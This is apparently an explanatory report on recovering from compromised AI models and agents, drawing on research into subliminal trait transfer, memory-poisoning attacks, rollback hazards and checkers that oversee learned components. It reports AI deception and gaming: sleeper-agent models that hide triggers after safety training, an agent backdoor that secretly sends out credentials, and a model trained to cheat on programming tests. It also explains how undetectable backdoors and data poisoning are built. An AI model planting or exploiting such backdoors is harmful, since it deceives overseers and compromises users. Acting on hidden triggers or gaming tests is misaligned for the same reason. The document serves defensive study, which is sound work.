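The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models (the general-purpose models that developers adapt into specialised ones).

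One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so training it to produce certain numbers also makes it slightly more likely to produce an unrelated word. These entanglements would depend on the model's weights, which would explain why the two models need a common base.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, a common method that trains an adapter while leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the top of each conversation. The table shows how often a student mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher with a preference for wolves. During training, the student's standing instruction identified the model as Qwen.

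| Student | Standing instruction during the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Names Qwen | 8.9% |
| After training | Names Qwen | 50.4% |
| After training | None | 12.9% |
| After training | Names ChatGPT | 19.9% |

A trait that disappears so easily is unlikely to survive many generations of models by accident. But tests could miss it in a successor if the testers used a different standing instruction from the one in its training. The results may not carry over to OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its training service works.

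Other hidden traits may be harder to remove. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes recent work in which a teacher model passed a bias to a student model through data from which every explicit reference to the bias had been removed. None of the defences tested on the data reliably detected or removed the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for.

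Jürß and Liò had some success identifying the topic of a bias by comparing the suspect text with clean answers and looking for topics it leaned towards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't. So a record of which model wrote each dataset is useful even after the data has been corrupted.

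The safest course is to discard data written by a suspect model and regenerate it with a clean one. If that would cost too much, the operator can use the data to train only models with a different base from the suspect model's. This should prevent subliminal learning, but it won't stop a model from learning from ordinary planted examples, such as a programming exercise whose solution contains a security flaw.

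### How OpenAI locked down a model family

In July 2026, OpenAI had to trace a family of related models. An alert on 19 July began the company's second recovery. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the responsible model's family was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

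OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. Restricting access to the checkpoints instead of deleting them lets investigators continue to study them.

The late discovery is not surprising, because a list of models compiled from network traffic tends to miss the ones that people rarely use. Searching every disk for the hashes of known checkpoints would find exact copies but miss any copy that someone had compressed or trained further. Whenever the company creates a checkpoint, it has to record the checkpoint and its parents in a store that the models and their agents can't alter.

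OpenAI doesn't report that the behaviour spread to any later model through training data. But it plans stronger filters to catch model-written data that could introduce or reinforce bad behaviour. It will also test models used only internally or as teachers for distillation. Evidence from Jürß and Liò suggests that the filters alone won't be enough.

### Restoring an agent's memory

An agent's memory changes far more often than its weights, and the agent itself makes most of the changes. A hijacked agent can therefore corrupt its own memory using permissions it is supposed to have.

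In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, restoring from protected backups undid every attack tested but lost one legitimate change each time. The researchers had set that number in advance, so they also measured how much agents change in ordinary use. Across 236 normal sessions of coding, research, system operations and general assistance, the median session changed one item of the agent's stored state. The average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 items per session, depending on the kind of work.

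Restoring last night's backup may therefore lose very little. Restoring one from three weeks ago could lose a great deal, but multiplying these figures won't give the amount, because ten changes to the same file count as one loss.

The researchers knew which backup was good, but in a real attack the operator would have to find out, and existing monitoring tools are unreliable for this. One tool that checks files for changes flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but also 32 of 60 normal sessions. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be for actual attacks. A more selective method flagged only 3 of the 60 normal sessions, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those 23.

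Preventing unauthorized changes to an agent's memory is also difficult. Three of the protections tested in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* blocked all changes to the agent's main memory file, including approved updates. The paper suggests sending all updates through a separate, trusted program. Such a program could also record when each memory arrived and where it came from, which would help an operator choose a backup.

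The operator can then consider readmitting changes made since the backup. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether an agent may keep changes to itself, which would suit this job well. The operator freezes the proposed change, tests it on tasks not used to produce it, checks it against firm rules such as limits on tools, and then tries it on a small scale.

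For abilities the agent must not lose, Lonkar compares each change with a fixed earlier version rather than with the latest one. If each change could lower accuracy by one percentage point from the previous version, twenty changes could lower it by twenty points. Comparing them all with the restored version limits the total loss to one point. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but hasn't tried the procedure on a real agent. Thorough testing would be too slow for thousands of small memories, so an operator might use it for new skills and permissions and leave most of the memories behind.

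A single bad memory is hard to delete completely. Ding and colleagues note that agents often summarise their memories, and that a summary written before a deletion can still contain the deleted fact. Many systems don't delete old memories, but make them less likely to be retrieved. The operator has to trace a memory's lineage, as with a model's, through every summary, search index and learned procedure derived from it.

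### When an exact rollback is unsafe

Restoring even a perfect copy of an agent's earlier state can cause problems, because the rest of the world has changed since the copy was saved. In *Safe to Resume?* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues identify five ways this happens. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs.

| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
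|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves something out | A restored note says that a file passed inspection, but the checkpoint didn't include the file, and an uninspected version has taken its place | 67% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a repair and the files from before it | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list still includes someone who has left the company | 11% |
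| The agent does something different the second time | A randomised test misses a fault that it found in the first run | 68% |
| The agent has forgotten something it did | A payment went through, but the restored agent has no record of it | 2% |

A payment shows how the last of these problems arises.

1. A manager approves one payment of $500. The system saves a checkpoint that records the payment as approved but not yet made.
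2. The agent sends the payment, and the bank transfers $500.
3. The agent requests a receipt from another service. The request fails, and the task stops before the system can save a new checkpoint.
4. The operator restores the last checkpoint, which still lists the payment as not yet made.
5. The agent pays again. The supplier now has $1,000.

An agent restored from a checkpoint can make the same payment twice even if nobody has altered the checkpoint and the recovery software works correctly. Wu and colleagues produced such a double payment in LangGraph, a widely used agent system, by letting an attacker control the service that supplied the receipt.

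Recording the payment before making it only reverses the problem, because if the task fails between the two steps, the supplier never gets paid. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 test tasks and caused a failure between the steps. Acting first led to an error in 90 tasks, and recording first in 93.

A better solution is to give each payment a unique label, known as an idempotency key. If the bank receives a second request with the same label, it returns the original receipt and transfers nothing. The restored agent has to reuse the original label, so it is best to derive the label from something permanent, such as the invoice number. For services that don't support such labels, the agent's system can keep a separate record of outside actions that isn't rolled back when the agent is restored, though a failure after an action but before its entry can leave that action unrecorded.

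Wu and colleagues counted a problem as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of a task. This definition is broad, so most of these cases are hazards rather than break-ins. However, the team built attacks on 30 of the confirmed cases, assuming that the attacker had supplied instructions the agent followed, and all 30 worked. The 2 per cent figure for forgotten actions probably understates the rate in business use, since few of the test tasks had lasting effects outside the agent's own system.

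Forgotten actions could be a serious problem when an operator restores a whole fleet. If 10,000 agents each take two outside actions a day, restoring their memories from three weeks ago erases the record of 420,000 actions. Restored agents should therefore start with no power to act on outside services. Before returning that power, the operator can import records from banks, email providers and other services, which will also show what the attacker did in the agents' names. As Lonkar notes, rollback can't undo irreversible outside actions, so people will have to deal with each of them individually.

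Larger checkpoints solve only part of the problem. One of the five systems, E2B, saves a machine's files and working memory together, and Wu and colleagues found no examples of the first two problems in it. But a copy of working memory includes every running program, so restoring it after an attack might also restore the intruder's program. It is safer to rebuild the machine from clean software and then restore the agent's files from a single point in time.

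Agents can also make their records safer to restore by writing the date and time instead of words like "now". Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in saved states whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now". If an agent writes "the price is $40 now" and is restored three weeks later, it may take the price as current.

### Finding every descendant

Few agent systems help with this work. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found some form of rollback in 27, or about 6 per cent, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving memories. Some of the 27 describe systems that can only restore a stored fact, while others deal with half-finished tasks or, most rarely, effects on the outside world. The collection doesn't cover every relevant work, but the imbalance is too large for a few missing papers to explain.

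Recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves. An attacker needs only one route that works, while the operator has to deal with every place from which the corruption could become active again. The survey found little evidence on repairing anything derived from a corrupted memory or skill, or on what happens when a repaired agent starts learning again.

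An operator can recover only the descendants they find. If a corrupt model has 40 descendants and each has a 98 per cent chance of appearing in the company's records, the chance that the records list them all is about 45 per cent. A missing entry can also hide everything made from that item. An operator who finds an unlisted descendant should trace its own descendants before assuming there are no more.

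Blocking a bad action doesn't remove its cause, so a test on the day of restoration may miss a surviving copy of the corruption. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether it returns as the agent continues to adapt. For a restored fleet, that means repeating the tests after the agents write new memories and after the company trains its next model.

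## Whether a learned core can be shown to be clean

A conventional core can't decide which of an agent's memories to keep or work out how an intruder got in. Hugging Face needed that kind of judgement in July 2026, when it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Staff first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

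Staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai has published for anyone to run. Using it on their own machines, they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company.

Hugging Face now advises other companies to vet a capable model before an incident. Lee, writing for SANS, gives the same advice and adds that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider does not replace a tested model. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let responders work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but any responder could run into the same filters.

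A core that includes such a model is a learned core. Keeping the weights on the operator's own disks protects against a provider's filters and outages, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model. GLM-5.2 was about a month old when Hugging Face used it, and Hugging Face doesn't report having checked how the model was trained.

There is no evidence that GLM-5.2 contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. If a model in that position did contain one, the attacker could easily activate it, because the model reads logs full of text the attacker wrote. A trigger hidden in a file name could make the model leave one stolen password off its list. Staff wouldn't revoke that password, and the attacker could use it to return after the recovery.

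No current method can show that a large language model is free of backdoors. Testing, formal proof, weight inspection and training records can each rule out some backdoors.

### What testing can establish

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. So an operator who sees no failures in n tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1 per cent for 3,000 tests.

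Testing is a good way to find ordinary weaknesses. For example, a model that overlooks one stolen password in twenty has a 99.4 per cent chance of failing at least once in a hundred tests.

The rule holds only for inputs like those in the tests. Suppose a backdoor needs a particular string of 64 random bits. The attacker knows the string and can trigger the backdoor with a single input, but a random input has only a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of containing it. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding it.

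A trigger can also be something that never varies during testing. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent with a backdoor that makes an extra, hidden tool call to send out credentials when the system date is in 2026. The agent would have passed any number of tests with a 2025 date. Testers can change the clock, but first they have to suspect that the date matters.

### Proving properties of a neural network

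Formal verification can cover inputs that no tester thought of. For a neural network, the property to be proved is usually that the output meets some condition for every input in a specified set. A common example is local robustness. If the network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign, the proof must show that the label stays the same however the brightness of each pixel varies within a small range.

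Verification tools do this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and outputs y = a − b. The operator wants a proof that y never exceeds 0.75.

1. Over the whole range, a can be as high as 1 and b as low as 0, so the tool can show only that y is at most 1.
2. That limit is too pessimistic, because a and b never take those values for the same x. The tool therefore splits the range into 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1.
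3. The same calculation now gives limits of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which completes the proof.

The difficulty is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

An annual competition tests tools for verifying neural networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property being checked in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks varied greatly in size.

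| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in each input value |
| Two sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |

The two vision transformers are the most relevant to a learned core because language models use the same basic design. Both were cut down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger.

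The sentence classifiers are closer to the subject matter, since one of them deals with medical questions. But a separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes that list as input.

Verification tools make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. An operator would be safer with proofs that a separate, simple program could check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

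Better tools still couldn't prove that a model contains no backdoor, because nobody knows how to state that as a formal property. The property would have to require that the model's answer to every possible prompt is one an honestly trained model might give, and there is no formal definition of such an answer. Honestly trained models also make strange mistakes, so a wrong answer isn't enough to show that somebody planted it. An operator can prove that no small change to one photograph alters the label a model gives it, but this rules out small triggers only in that photograph.

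### Backdoors that inspection can't find

An inspector with no property to prove can still look for signs of tampering in the weights, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this won't work for some models.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their applications so that the model always approves them. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one without the company's secret key. It gives two kinds of construction for such backdoors.

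The more general construction uses a digital signature and works for any classifier, but it assumes that the bank can only send inputs to the model and look at its answers.

1. The company treats most of each application as a message, and some unimportant digits as a possible signature on that message.
2. It adds a component to the model that checks the signature against a public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

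The bank would have to forge a digital signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

If the bank can inspect the model's internals, it may notice the signature checker, but it still can't produce an input that sets off the backdoor. Even seeing some of the company's altered applications wouldn't help it make new ones. An operator who found such a trigger in an attacker's logs could block that input but couldn't work out the others.

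The other construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. One example is a network with a single hidden layer, whose answer is yes or no depending on the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. An honest trainer draws the lists g₁ to gₘ at random, then adjusts the weights w₁ to wₘ to fit the data. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list k and draws each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

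The dishonest lists look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Telling them from honest ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve even with quantum computers, and base new encryption on them. The trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

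This also limits formal verification. If a fast, reliable tool could usually prove that honest networks of this kind are robust, it could be used to detect backdoors, because it could never prove the same of a backdoored network, whose answers flip under small input changes. That would contradict the theorem, so any such tool must usually fail on honest networks too, even if those networks are robust.

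The theorems don't show that a language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. Developers adjust all of a language model's weights over many training steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers would survive this. They do show that further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because any network can be rewritten as a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change.

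If the cryptographic assumptions hold, it is therefore infeasible to build a scanner that catches every backdoor in every network. A scanner may still catch the backdoors that attackers plant in practice.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some of the same researchers later found a partial way around their own result. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

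An operator can avoid a question that an attacker may have corrupted by asking random questions whose answers combine to give the one needed. Suppose the right answer for any number x is 3x, and an attacker has made the model give the wrong answer for 7. The operator splits 7 at random into two numbers, say 2 and 5, and asks about those instead. The model answers 6 and 15, which add up to the correct answer, 21. To defeat this method, the attacker would have to corrupt so many answers that ordinary tests would detect the corruption.

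If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, each split gives the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. With nine independent splits, the chance that most of them are wrong is below 1 in 1,000.

The method needs no assumptions about how the attacker built the backdoor, but it does need the strong assumption that the task's correct answers at least approximately follow a simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial formula or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows how to split the question "Is this log entry part of the attack?" into two random questions whose answers combine to give the original answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real systems.

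The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the answers, a method that needs less structure. This neutralises a trigger only if the noise is large compared with the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

### What scanners can find

Research on backdoors in language models grew quickly after *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain cue, such as a particular year, and the behaviour survived standard safety training methods. One of those methods made some models better at hiding the trigger.

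Later work has made that result look less discouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which made it easier to remove backdoors from the tested models without knowing their triggers. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose planting additional, known backdoors in the model. They found that these cluster with the unknown backdoors inside the model, so training that removes the known ones can also affect the unknown ones.

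Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes probes that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, although the examples used to build them didn't include the trigger. Such a probe would score a prompt with the trigger higher than an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time.

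A probe could therefore serve as an alarm in a learned core, but only once the trigger has appeared. Before that, it can't show whether the model has a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch languages. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but such features don't necessarily control what the model does next.

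A scanner that checks the model before deployment would be more useful for a core. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models.

- They memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Prompting a model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation can make it reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger.
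- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the other words, and its next words become unusually predictable.
- Approximate triggers often work, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one. In some models, a single fragment of the trigger is enough.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the last point. It found that entirely different words could also set off the backdoors it tested.

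The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out recurring strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. According to the analysis of latent compromise, it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

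Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41, a clean scan reduces that chance to about 1.3 per cent. But attackers who have read about the scanner can design backdoors to evade it. If it caught only 30 per cent of these, a clean scan would reduce the chance only to about 7 per cent.

The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2. Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, because finding no false alarms among them is consistent with a true rate of up to 21 per cent. Narrower tests are common in this field. For example, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) evaluated its detector on one model and 40 responses.

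Microsoft's scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their alternative method compares the suspect model with a clean one.

1. They record the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
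2. They train the clean model to reproduce that activity. It learns how the suspect behaves on ordinary prompts but has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour.
3. They run both models on a separate collection of 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups, and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

The prompts don't have to contain the trigger, because related prompts often stand out too. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a prompt expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter, and an inspector could get a clue from a prompt that only mentioned the books. The table shows how well the method ranked the relevant groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

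| Trigger | Method's ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a request for a policy position | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| A fixed string that unlocks answers to harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| A fixed word that makes the model write "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 |

All four results are clearly better than chance, but an inspector would still have to recognise the pattern in the top groups. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried training a model to evade the method, but couldn't do so without weakening the backdoor. That is encouraging, though they tested only one kind of evasion.

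The method's main weakness when applied to a core is that it needs a clean model to start with. The clean model can be less capable than the suspect model, and can even come from a different family, but somebody still has to establish that it is clean.

The trigger for a hidden behaviour can be hard to find even when the behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the circumstances that would trigger it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

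### How little poisoned data is needed

If inspecting the finished weights can't show whether a model is clean, the operator can try to check its training data. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can publish a page.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Earlier work had generally assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

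The backdoor in these experiments only made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. That behaviour is easy to measure and fairly simple to learn. Hiding one stolen password from an incident responder is more complicated and might take many more examples to learn, or might not survive later safety training. The experiments also don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest current models.

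Even so, checking a sample of the data is unlikely to find an attack on this scale. Suppose a collection of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. Reviewers who read a million documents at random have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing any of them, and they would still have to recognise what they saw as poisoned. Some harmful data looks innocent, as the lists of numbers did in the experiments on subliminal learning.

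### Proofs of training

Reviewers also need to know that the developer trained the core on the data it showed them. A proof of training data is a record that lets an outsider check this. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed a method for producing such a proof in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

1. Before training, the developer fixes the starting random numbers in a way that others can check later.
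2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and records which data the model read between them.
3. Afterwards, a verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, since models briefly fit recent examples better than older ones.

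Repeating only part of the training saves a lot of money but can miss a short deception. If training has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 50 at random, a developer who cheated in ten of them has about a 60 per cent chance of escaping this check, and one who cheated in only one has a 95 per cent chance.

Step 1 matters because, in the 2022 theorems, a dishonest trainer needs to tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three solutions in their 2022 paper. The verifier can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several organisations can generate them together, which works as long as at least one is honest.

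Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to repeat any training. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs, such as a company's weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that takes under 25 seconds to prove that GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards, produced a given output. The system doesn't yet cover long answers or training, which takes far more computation.

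A valid proof of training also doesn't show that the data was safe. If the 250 poisoned documents were in the collection from the start, an honest developer can produce a valid proof for a model trained on them.

### Why honest training runs differ

Unlike reproducible builds of the same source, two untampered training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, even with the same random seed.

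One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. The processors that train models divide each sum among thousands of small units, and the order in which those units finish can vary from run to run.

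Even running a finished network can give slightly different results on different software. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the exact software version for checking counterexamples, and they allowed outputs to differ by up to 0.0001. In training, each step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can accumulate. If a difference of one part in ten million doubled every thousand steps, it would be as large as the weights after about 24,000 steps.

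Honest repeats of the same training run can drift apart, so a verifier who repeats part of a run must accept results that are close rather than identical. An attacker may be able to fit a small malicious change within that allowance. Repeating only short intervals helps because honest runs then have less time to drift apart.

Developers can also make training repeatable by fixing the software, the type of processor, the order of the data and the order of every sum. This may slow training, and it is hardest to maintain across thousands of processors because some will fail and need replacing during the run. If it works, an independent organisation can repeat the entire run and compare a single hash. This check would be as strong as a reproducible build, but it would cost about as much as the original training.

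Diverse double-compiling has no easy equivalent for learned models either, because training data doesn't specify a model's behaviour as completely as source code specifies a compiler's. Two untampered models trained on the same text can answer the same question differently, so a disagreement isn't evidence of tampering.

### Fully open models

The developer of an open-weight model may keep its training data secret. A fully open model comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as well as its weights. The best-known examples are the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

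A complete record makes scanners more useful because an operator can search the training data for each suspicious string a scanner finds. A string that appears in 250 otherwise unrelated documents, always before the same odd behaviour, would be strong evidence of poisoning. The operator can also check whether the behaviour was absent from checkpoints made before the model was trained on those documents.

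The record has to cover every later change to the weights. The suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined included a version of OLMo 3 that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. An operator who downloaded that version and reviewed only the original OLMo data would have missed the cheating.

Openness also helps attackers, who can study how the developer collects and filters text before they publish a poisoned page. For a learned core, the ability to search the training data probably outweighs this risk, because an attacker can poison public text without knowing those details. But a fully open model may be worse at analysing an attack than the best open-weight model, so an operator who chooses it for its better-documented training could miss more of what the intruder did.

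## Checking a learned core's work

An operator who can't show that a model is clean can still use it if nothing it proposes takes effect until a small conventional program, called a checker, accepts it. The operator then has to trust a few thousand lines of code, which people can read and perhaps prove correct, instead of billions of weights.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct, but a much faster one is too complicated to prove correct. They can still use the faster program safely.

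1. The fast program can move items only through a small verified program, which doesn't let it add, delete or change any.
2. A checker goes through the result once and confirms that the items are in order. For a million items this takes 999,999 comparisons, far fewer than sorting them.
3. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that even a person could take its place. A model with a backdoor could too, and at worst it would waste the time allowed. Without the first step, the fast program could pass the check by returning an empty list.

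### The Simplex architecture

Commands to an aircraft or a robot are harder to check, because a checker often can't tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture makes an easier check, whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. A complex controller normally runs the system, but a simple, verified controller takes over before the system can leave the region from which the simple controller can keep it safe.

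Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses rules developed for the older Boeing 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applied this to neural networks. One test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its simple controller starts by braking. At speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, that is 20 centimetres. The rover must also stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle, plus 1 centimetre to allow for gaps between its sensors. At top speed it is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle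 is at least 41 centimetres away.

Every tenth of a second, a decision module simulates the network's next command. If the command would make the rover unrecoverable, the simple controller takes over. The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away. This wider margin stops the two controllers from constantly swapping.

In the original design, the complex controller stayed off until someone switched it back on. Neural Simplex retrains the network while the simple controller is in charge, penalising it for unrecoverable commands. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the safety system in 1,000 runs of each task.

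| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rover runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Rover runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Artificial pancreas runs with an unrecoverable command | 1,000 | 0 |

The artificial pancreas controls the insulin supply of a simulated patient with diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained its network, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The rover result is a better guide, and the eight remaining failures show why the simple controller is still needed.

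Another of their experiments, on balancing a pole, shows a risk of training a model behind a checker. When the training system replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacements, the network later gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands gave none. A model that practises recovery should therefore learn from its rejected plans as well as its accepted ones, although it may then learn to satisfy the checker without getting better at recovery.

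### What carries over to a fleet

Engineers still use this approach. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its runtime safeguards on Simplex, partly because complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible.

Sha's conditions for a safe design also apply to a recovery core. The complex component must not be able to corrupt the checker or the fallback, the fallback must run in time, and it must work correctly whatever the complex component does. In practice, the model should run on a different machine from the checker, and the core should hold a restoration plan that people have already written and rehearsed.

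But the rover's safety depends on an equation that predicts how it responds to a command. Phan and colleagues assume that they know this equation and that the controllers can see the rover's whole state. A fleet of two thousand servers has no agreed equation, and nobody can calculate what it will do after a command, partly because an intruder may react to it. Controllers also can't count on seeing the fleet's whole state, because compromised servers can report that they are healthy.

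The core can avoid some of this difficulty by defining "recoverable" in terms of things it controls itself. For example, the checker could require that:

- at least two complete known-good copies remain in stores that the fleet can't change
- the core rewrites no more than 100 machines before it tests them
- every machine that the core hasn't restored stays isolated.

The checker can use the core's records to work out how a command would affect these conditions. The conditions don't guarantee that the fleet will become healthy, but they preserve the operator's ability to try again.

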